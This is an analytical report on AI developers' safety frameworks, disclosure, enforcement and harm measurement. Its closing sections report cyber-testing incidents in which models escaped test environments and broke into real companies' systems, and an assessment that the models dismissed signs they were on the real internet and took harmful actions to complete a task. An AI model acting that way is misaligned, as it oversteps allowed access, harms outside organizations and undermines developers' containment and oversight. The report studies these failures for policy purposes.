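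The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement ready.

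### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if its competitors do. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the same revision introduced stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. Both descriptions can be true, because a framework can set stronger requirements for normal conditions and still let the developer relax them when competitors do.

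Other developers have versions of the same idea. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Anthropic said in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released a similar model without them. Version 3.4 of the policy has an appendix on competitors.

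Each developer can defend such a clause. If another company already sells a model with a dangerous ability, a developer that holds back its own model loses customers and may prevent little harm. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

But a rule that makes sense for one company can fail when everyone follows it. Suppose two developers each promise that a new model will add no more than 5 percent to the risk posed by the other's latest model. They take turns releasing models and go right up to the limit each time. After ten releases, the risk is about 63 percent higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though neither developer has broken its promise. The second release would already have exceeded a fixed limit of, say, 10 percent above the starting level.

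Frameworks with exit clauses have become more alike, but the clauses make them all weaker. A common text that kept these clauses would not help. The clauses are also one of the better arguments for a binding common threshold, because a developer has less reason to ask for an exit if it knows its rivals face the same limit.

### What developers disclose

The nearest thing to a common reporting format for AI developers is the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which is based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 for organizations developing advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has asked organizations to report voluntarily, in a standard structure, how their practices match that code, including how they identify and manage risks.

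Nineteen organizations submitted the first set of answers, according to OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the first round eventually produced 25 reports. The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, which is meant particularly to bring in small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). Organizations can now report at any time.

In the OECD's 2025 report *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed answers from 20 organizations. These included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, Fujitsu and NTT, as well as advisory firms and educational institutions (EACCNY, *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*). The main finding was that many were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, such as attacking their own systems to find weaknesses.

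This is weak evidence that the framework changed anything. The organizations volunteered and described their own work, and there is no earlier round of answers to compare with this one. A developer that had tested its models for years could have reported what it already did.

Brookings, an American research institute, studied the first round using the reports, surveys and interviews. It thought the framework could become an important advance, partly because business customers could use the reports to compare AI products. That comparison works only if similar answers describe similar practices. Suppose two developers both report that experts tried to misuse their model before release, but one hired five people for a week and the other hired fifty for three months. A customer who read only the answers would think both models were tested equally thoroughly.

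Attracting smaller firms, as planned, will give the OECD a fuller picture of the industry. But a firm that builds a customer-service tool on another company's model has different risks from the company that trained the model, so the reports may become harder to compare unless the questions separate the two kinds of business.

Researchers can get more comparable information by asking precise questions and checking the answers themselves. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does this with 100 indicators, covering what went into a model, the model itself and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies scores ranging from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM). The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

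Part of that fall comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But companies that had taken part before also scored lower, including Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Some stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that still scored well, reported the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

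The index's history is better evidence that a common format can change behaviour. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they asked every company to report on the same 100 indicators and followed up on the request. Within months, each company they had scored before had published something new. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

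The effect didn't last. In 2025 some companies did not submit a report, so the researchers collected the information on six of them, including Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so part of the decline may be because fewer companies did so.

The type of customer a developer sells to seems to explain more of the differences in scores than shared frameworks do. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 78, while a middle group that included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 36. Business customers can ask difficult questions before they sign a contract, much as foreign investors could ask for better accounts. No member of the Frontier Model Forum, whose purpose includes sharing good practice, scored above the middle group.

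Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the index than other companies. Wan and colleagues found that most of the difference came from matters such as usage policies, not from information about training. The companies chose whether to sign, and the code was only a few months old when the index appeared, so it probably had little effect on their scores. The code's effect will be hard for outsiders to assess, because signatories send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and the public gets a summary.

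### Comparing developers on cyberattacks

A model's ability to help with cyberattacks is a good case for judging comparability, because every leading developer worries about it and several use the same tests. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models with strong hacking abilities and published long reports on them, known as system cards.

OpenAI judges its models against fixed levels in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, OpenAI won't release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only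 a general goal. OpenAI set out these conditions before it released GPT-6 Astra.

Level 3 in OpenAI's newer framework uses almost the same words, so the company's two documents agree. Meta's 2025 framework set a different threshold. One outcome it was meant to prevent was a fully automated break-in to a company-sized network with up-to-date protection, and a model crossed the threshold only if no other tool would make this possible.

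A test from December 2026 shows that the same ability could meet a risk threshold, fall short of it or be treated as irrelevant, depending on the framework. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, used a simulated company network in which the testers had not planted any way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models found one and solved the test. That is close to the outcome Meta described, but it is not enough by itself to meet OpenAI's first condition, which requires success against many critical systems. Meta could also argue that a model of its own with the same ability would add nothing unique, because OpenAI's models can already do it.

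The developers' conclusions are also hard to compare. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarizes its cyber tests by calling these models the strongest it has released. The table shows both conclusions.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Can a reader compare them? |
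|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Critical | Strongest overall of any Anthropic model so far, with Fable 5.1 | No, one is a level and the other a ranking |
| What the conclusion refers to | A written description of dangerous abilities | Earlier Anthropic models | No |
| Shared tests | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | Only if the test conditions were the same |

The two tests in the last row are the most promising basis for a comparison. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did much better than its Claude Opus 5 on both. But no model can score above 100 percent, so ExploitBench can't show whether another model is more dangerous than Astra. To compare ExploitGym scores, a reader would need to know how long each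 model had, how many attempts it could make, which tools it used and whether its safeguards were on. Wan and colleagues found that developers often reveal too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat a test.

Developers could reach different verdicts even if their models got the same score under the same conditions. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify a score on ExploitGym, and OpenAI says that it makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. Suppose two developers each have a model that scores 42 percent. One might rate its model below the threshold because it decides that the score doesn't prove the model can attack many critical systems, while the other might rate its model above the threshold because it decides that it can't rule that ability out. OpenAI says it has sometimes taken the second, more cautious approach.

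So a higher rating may mean a more dangerous model or a more careful developer. A reader who preferred the model with the lower rating would sometimes reward the company that looked less hard for risks. Accounting estimates cause the same problem, as with the two carmakers and their engines. A common definition of "Critical" would solve only part of it, because developers would also have to agree on the tests, the conditions and how much doubt is enough to trigger the rating.

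Tests by a single outside body avoid most of these problems. The AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on the same network, all with safeguards off, so differences in their results likely reflect real differences between the models. If it published the same test for models from several developers, readers could compare companies without relying on the companies' own labels.

### Serious adopters, label adopters and the rest

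OpenAI provides the clearest recent sign of a framework affecting practice. On 7 August 2026, it decided that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level. It then began monitoring Astra whenever the model ran with tools, and required its strictest security for work involving Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that type was still on hold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that wanted only the label would not normally accept these delays and the extra computing.

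A security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had alarmed OpenAI in the same weeks, so the framework doesn't explain everything OpenAI did. The extra monitoring of Astra is the part most closely tied to the rating. Because the threshold was OpenAI's own, the episode suggests that a framework can change what a developer does, but not that a shared framework would. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its current approach.

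xAI looks more like a label adopter. Its framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A draft of the framework had also included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues report both facts, though they don't show that one caused the other. A year later the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

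Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but two years later had no full framework for anyone to examine. Customers can't tell from the signatures alone how either company manages risk.

Most of the evidence fits neither group. Anthropic has become more open about its risks but has given up a promise to stop, and whether that counts as serious depends on what it does when a model turns out to be dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework no longer names three councils, but the company may have kept them all. A developer that says it "may" pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses, so even a complete record of its decisions wouldn't show a breach.

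Outside reviewers could settle some of these cases if they had enough access and freedom. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, a third party would check about once a year whether staff had followed the procedures, but not whether the results were safe. G42 also promised annual external audits, and OpenAI promised outside tests of some safeguards.

None of the 12 frameworks included a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all of them scored zero on that criterion. A developer could therefore invite evaluators, receive a worrying result and publish only the favorable parts without breaking its framework.

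## Who checks compliance with AI risk frameworks

Evaluators invited by a developer see only what the developer agrees to show them. Regulators can demand more, and the European Commission has had the power to do so since August 2026. American authorities and the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 also check on developers, but they see different things and can impose different penalties.

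### The European Commission's powers

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules themselves. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that it can use in turn:

1. *Demand information.* The office can require technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
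2. *Evaluate the model.* If the documents are not enough, or the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. *Order changes.* The office can require a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can restrict the model's sale, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

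Before the second and third steps, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Binding commitments would differ from developers' own frameworks, which developers can rewrite whenever they like.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

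Suppose that developer would earn an extra €300 million by skipping some required tests and releasing a model early. Even the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the Commission was more likely than not to find the breach and impose the full amount. An order to stop selling the model could cost the developer more than the fine, but the office would still have to find the breach first.

Finding breaches takes staff, and Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a complaint form, a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*,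 2026). Whistleblowers could be especially valuable because they may know about undocumented tests.

The Commission also plans to trust companies that signed the code of practice more than those that did not. Non-signatories such as Meta can expect more requests for information. Trusting signatories saves time for a small office, but a signature only labels a company as following the code, and accounting researchers found that labels were weak evidence of what a company does.

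Each EU member state enforced IFRS separately, but a single office now enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models across the whole EU. Christoph contrasts this with EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities have enforced the same text, some slowly and inconsistently. National authorities will still enforce the AI Act for most other AI systems, including most high-risk ones, so enforcement could be slow and inconsistent there too.

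### The first requests and the research exemption

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests also covered copyright.

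Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to expect that question, because AI agents at both companies had escaped from tests over the summer and hacked other organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as an investigation. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where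 they had affected the EU, what the companies had since changed, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could start that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It had therefore used only the first of its three powers on these incidents.

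The Commission may also lack the authority to punish what happened. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The text of the Act partly supports both sides. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. That supports the Commission, since a duty covering development would mean little if it started only after release. The exemption in Article 2 also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an agent's accidental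 escape fits that definition poorly. The answer may also depend on whether the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

Legislators sensibly wanted the exemption to spare scientists from having to satisfy a regulator before every experiment. But if the lawyers' reading is right, the AI Act would not cover a new model when its developer knows least about what it can do. A court could exempt tests on closed systems but not tests in which a model can reach other people's computers.

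An investigation could have some effect long before a fine. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others soon after the law applied to them. None of these cases led to a fine within a year, but he says platforms began to take compliance more seriously. He doesn't measure this, so a similar effect for AI is a reasonable expectation more than a finding.

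Written answers may also be wrong. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power, and to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

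### Enforcement that waited for a standard

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

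The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives another reason besides late standards: member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies meant to check compliance. The EU had made the duties depend on standards and bodies that did not yet exist.

Supporters of the delay argue that it's unfair to expect companies to meet a requirement before they know what it involves. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the aim was to give companies access to standards, specifications and guidelines before the duties began. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the purpose similarly. The delay may also prevent wasted effort, since a company that built its own risk process in 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the European standard came out. An inspector would also have struggled to prove that the first version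 was inadequate.

Any harm from the delay falls on the people the rules were meant to protect. In the earlier example, hiring software wrongly rejected qualified women at a rate 4 percentage points higher than qualified men. If it screens 10,000 qualified women a month, that gap would mean 400 extra wrongful rejections a month, or 6,400 over the 16-month delay. Discrimination law still applies in the meantime, and the delay causes these rejections only if the company would have found and fixed the gap under the original deadline.

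The EU had alternatives. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the high-risk duties could legally have applied without them, and the Act lets the Commission write its own common specifications when standards are late. For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice instead of a formal standard. The code leaves a lot unspecified, but it allowed the AI Office to start asking questions in 2026.

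Harmonization delayed enforcement in this case. In accounting, shares became easier to trade mainly in countries that brought in new inspectors, including Japan, which had not adopted IFRS. A government that waits for a shared text before it starts inspections may therefore be delaying the more useful of the two. This argument is weaker for high-risk AI, though, because Japan's inspectors already had detailed national standards to enforce.

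### California and the Federal Trade Commission

Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They also have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, which may worry more about bad publicity than the penalty.

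The state mainly receives documents. It lacks the AI Office's power to evaluate models, and it holds each developer to the framework that the developer wrote. However, its law applies even to models that aren't on sale, which the EU may not be able to reach. Developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The duty to report incidents is narrower. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that hacks a company without hurting anyone might not qualify on that ground.

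At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry under its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC was still gathering evidence at that point.

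The FTC can question people under oath, which is a better way to find out whether staff followed a policy than reading the policy. It also doesn't need a common AI standard, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers under any framework. But a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception, and the agency focuses on consumers, while a dangerous model could also harm other people.

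Both American checks on compliance could change. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws, and an FTC inquiry depends on the priorities of the agency's leader.

### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

Companies that want a certificate hire a certifier, and the audit follows the same pattern as for other management-system standards:

1. *Scope.* The company decides which parts of its business and which AI activities the certificate will cover. It also lists which of the standard's 38 controls it applies and gives its reasons for leaving any out.
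2. *Documents.* The auditors read the company's policies, its method for rating risks, its impact assessments and the results of its own internal audits. They decide whether the company is ready for the next stage.
3. *Sampling.* The auditors interview staff and follow selected cases through the records. With the hiring software, they might ask who approved the last update, look for the test report and check that a manager had signed off the remaining risk.
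4. *Decision.* The company has to correct any serious failings. Someone at the certifier who did not carry out the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate, which typically lasts three years.
5. *Surveillance.* The auditors come back every year for a smaller check and carry out a fuller one before the certificate expires.

Sampling makes audits affordable, but it can miss isolated failures. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems and skipped the impact assessment for four of them. If the auditors pick eight systems at random, the chance that they miss all four is about 39 percent. If the company skipped only one assessment, the chance of missing it is 80 percent. Auditors can do better by concentrating on the riskiest systems, if the company has identified them correctly. Sampling is better at detecting widespread carelessness than a single dangerous failure, and the single failure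 is the main worry with frontier models.

As Dhiman points out, the standard governs processes, so even a perfect audit would not establish that a model is safe. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its procedure for testing a model's hacking abilities, but doesn't repeat the test or judge whether the model should be on sale.

The company also chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient rival, though one that approves everybody may lose its accreditation. International rules try to limit this conflict of interest by forbidding certifiers to advise a client on the management system they will audit. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, requires certifiers of AI management systems to use auditors who understand AI and its particular risks, as well as management systems in general. That knowledge should help auditors recognize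 a poor risk assessment, but the standard gives them no new right to see a model and no power to penalize anyone.

Several leading companies hold certificates, which vary in scope. Amazon announced one in November 2024 for four of its cloud services, including Bedrock, which offers models from Amazon and other developers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned one for its AI management system. Microsoft's certificates include one for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. A certificate for a cloud service covers how the company manages that service, which is useful to a business customer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that an auditor has examined how other companies trained the models available on the service.

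The fall in workplace injuries under OHSAS 18001 suggests that private certification can still be useful when the client pays the certifier. But a warehouse manager can soon see whether a new procedure reduces accidents, while an AI developer may get no such feedback on whether its procedures prevent a rare catastrophe.

### Proposals for an AI audit standards board

Some researchers want AI audits to become more like financial audits. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing more audit standards for AI is "not just insufficient, but actively harmful", because the standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. It proposes a permanent board to keep audit methods current.

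Manheim and colleagues use ChatGPT to illustrate how quickly AI products change. In less than a year, OpenAI replaced the model behind it and enabled it to work with images, so an audit designed for the original version would have missed much of what the product could do. Other people can also change what a model does. In 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which ran copies of a language model together to carry out multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, OpenAI had not anticipated this when it evaluated the underlying model.

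The board that Manheim and colleagues propose would have auditors examine how a company develops a model as well as the finished model. Someone who tampers with training data, for example, can leave a flaw that tests of the finished model don't reveal. Before training, a developer could also record what it expects the model to be able to do, so that auditors can look for surprises afterwards. Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to assess safety culture, as American aviation inspectors do when they ask employees how important safety is in their work.

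The proposal addresses the objection that common rules freeze today's methods, but it is less convincing on compliance. Manheim and colleagues compare their board with the bodies that write accounting standards, including the one responsible for IFRS. The IFRS body keeps its standards up to date but doesn't inspect companies, and practice continued to vary between countries that used its standards. A closer model might be the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It writes rules for auditors, inspects audit firms and can fine them.

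Financial auditors also have advantages that no board could create by writing standards. Their profession has examinations and licences, and a bad auditor can lose the right to practise. In many countries, investors or clients can sue an auditor whose negligence cost them money. Company law typically entitles auditors to see a company's books and get explanations from its staff. Manheim and colleagues stress this access because it lets auditors examine confidential records without publishing them.

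An outside evaluator of an AI model normally has only the rights that its contract with the developer gives it, and may not be free to publish what it finds. A law could change this fairly quickly by guaranteeing evaluators access and the right to publish a conclusion.

Auditors' liability would be harder to copy. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm how much money a company has, but an AI evaluator who finds no dangerous ability can't be sure there is none, because a better method might reveal one later. If courts held evaluators responsible for every danger they missed, few would take the work, or they would qualify their conclusions so heavily that readers learned little. A fairer rule would hold them responsible for failing to use the methods that competent evaluators use, and a standards board could help define those methods.

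### Which checks resemble the ones that mattered in accounting

In the five countries where share trading improved most after 2005, the main change was that public inspectors began choosing which accounts to examine. The table compares these inspectors' position with that of the people who check on AI developers.

| | Who decides what to examine | What they can see | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
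| Accounting inspectors | The inspectors | Accounts and the company's explanations | Varied by country; the German panel disclosed errors publicly |
| EU AI Office | The office | Documents, models and source code | Fines, orders and removal from the market |
| California | The state | Published frameworks, incident reports and risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation, through the courts |
| FTC | The agency | Documents and testimony | Legal action over unfair or deceptive practices |
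| ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | The company sets the scope, and auditors choose the sample | Records and staff within that scope | Refusal or loss of the certificate |
| Invited evaluators | The developer, by contract | Whatever the contract allows | Usually nothing |

The AI Office comes closest. It can start an inquiry without a complaint and investigate beyond a developer's documents, and a developer can't replace it with a more lenient checker. It also oversees so few companies that, with enough staff, it could examine every leading developer, whereas the accounting inspectors examined only some companies each year.

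If inspectors caused the improvement in accounting, they did so by comparing individual accounts with detailed standards and finding errors. The AI Office has not yet done this kind of work, and by early December 2026 it had announced no comparable findings. The code it applies is also looser than the accounting standards, because each developer can propose its own risk tiers. An inspector can more easily show that a developer ignored its tiers than that it set them too high.

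Certifiers and invited evaluators resemble the private auditors used in accounting. Listed companies in the EU had such auditors before and after 2005, so their presence can't explain why trading improved in some countries and not in others. The external auditors that American AI companies promised in their September 2026 accord with the White House would fill the same role. They may still be necessary, since a small team of inspectors can do more when someone else has already checked the records. But a government that relied on them alone would be copying the part of the accounting system that existed before the gains began.

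## Whether AI risk frameworks have reduced harm

Researchers have measured injuries under OHSAS 18001, but nobody has yet measured in the same way whether AI risk frameworks reduce harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited" and that it was too early to judge the effects of new laws in the EU, South Korea and California. No study since the report's publication in February appears to have compared the harm developers caused before and after they adopted a framework.

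### Why the evidence is thin

The worst harms that frontier safety frameworks address are rare or have never happened. Until someone uses a model to build a biological weapon, a developer with excellent safeguards will have the same record on that harm as a developer with none. As with explosions at chemical plants, even ten years without an incident could be luck.

Researchers studying more common harms depend largely on what companies choose to reveal. Bengio and colleagues say the lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well current practices work or how consistently developers apply them.

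AI models also change faster than factories. A foundry has mostly the same furnaces before and after it earns a certificate, but a developer may release a far more capable model a few months after adopting a framework. If incidents then increase, the framework may still have prevented others.

Finally, there is no good comparison group. Most leading developers published their frameworks within about two years of one another. Developers without a framework, such as Mistral and Z.ai, also differ from the rest in their models, customers and home governments.

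Experts can estimate the effect of mitigations before outcomes are known. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks if companies and governments carried on as they were, but above 10 percent for only five if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations".

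The experts therefore expected risk management to help. But the study recorded their beliefs. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent threshold, and "pragmatic mitigations" could include much more than developers' current frameworks.

### What incident counts measure

Several organizations keep databases of AI incidents, but the number of records depends on how they count. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into another organization's system during a security test. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page lists this as one incident with three reports.

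The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has at least three records of the same event. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the victim's system. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), from the same day, says no damage occurred. Four days later, OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) combined Meta's case with others from OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding up the records would count Meta's case three times and count the several companies' cases in the last record as one.

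Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly a developer searches. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident, from January.

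Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe. The incidents were months old, but Anthropic's count had risen from zero to four in a few weeks because it searched for them, so a developer that never looked could still truthfully say that it knew of none.

More use of AI can also raise the count. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reports that misuse incidents have grown "precipitously". It also reports that revenue from the most advanced models rose by over 400 percent in a year, which suggests much heavier use. The table uses invented figures to show how a similar pattern could arise.

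| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people give to AI | 100 million | 500 million |
| Harmful events per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 500 |
| Share that somebody reports | 25% | 50% |
| Events reported | 50 | 250 |
| Records per reported event | 1 | 2 |
| Records in the database | 50 | 500 |

The number of records rises tenfold, although each task has become half as dangerous. The public is still worse off, because there are 300 more harmful events. A government deciding how much help victims need should look at the total number of harmful events, but a researcher judging a framework also needs the rate per task. Incident databases can't supply that rate, because they don't record the tasks that went well.

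### Security tests that reached real companies

The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-documented recent failures at developers with their own safety frameworks. All of them began with a test of how well a model can hack. In these tests, the developer asks the model to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's network, typically with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. An outside firm, Irregular, was involved in the tests at all three developers. The models should not have had internet access, but they did, and they broke into real organizations' systems.

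The table sets out what each developer had in place and what it has said about the response.

| | Company framework | What happened | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Four incidents, the earliest in January 2026 | Stronger isolation, live monitoring and new rules for testing partners |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Models entered three companies' systems in May 2026 | Changes to its partner's testing processes |
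| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | A model entered one organization's system | An investigation and a promised report |

Frontier safety frameworks treat testing as a protection, but in these cases the tests themselves put outsiders at risk. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had spent months strengthening its security before the summer but had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Google's framework covers both cyberattacks and models that act against their developers' intentions, so it included the general danger even if it didn't mention that testing could cause it.

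It is less clear what Meta's framework required. In a letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta had adequate rules for deciding when to reduce a model's safeguards during testing. Meta promised to publish a report after its investigation, according to Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Later in August, EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) noted that Meta had not released a full report or confirmed a claim that its model had altered the victim's systems.

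### What failed

The immediate cause was a configuration error. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

The error lasted for months because oversight was weak. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. The first two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions either. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Each side could therefore assume that the other had closed the network.

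The models' conduct was also a cause. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. But *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anyone who had classified the incidents by cause in August would have had to reclassify them in September.

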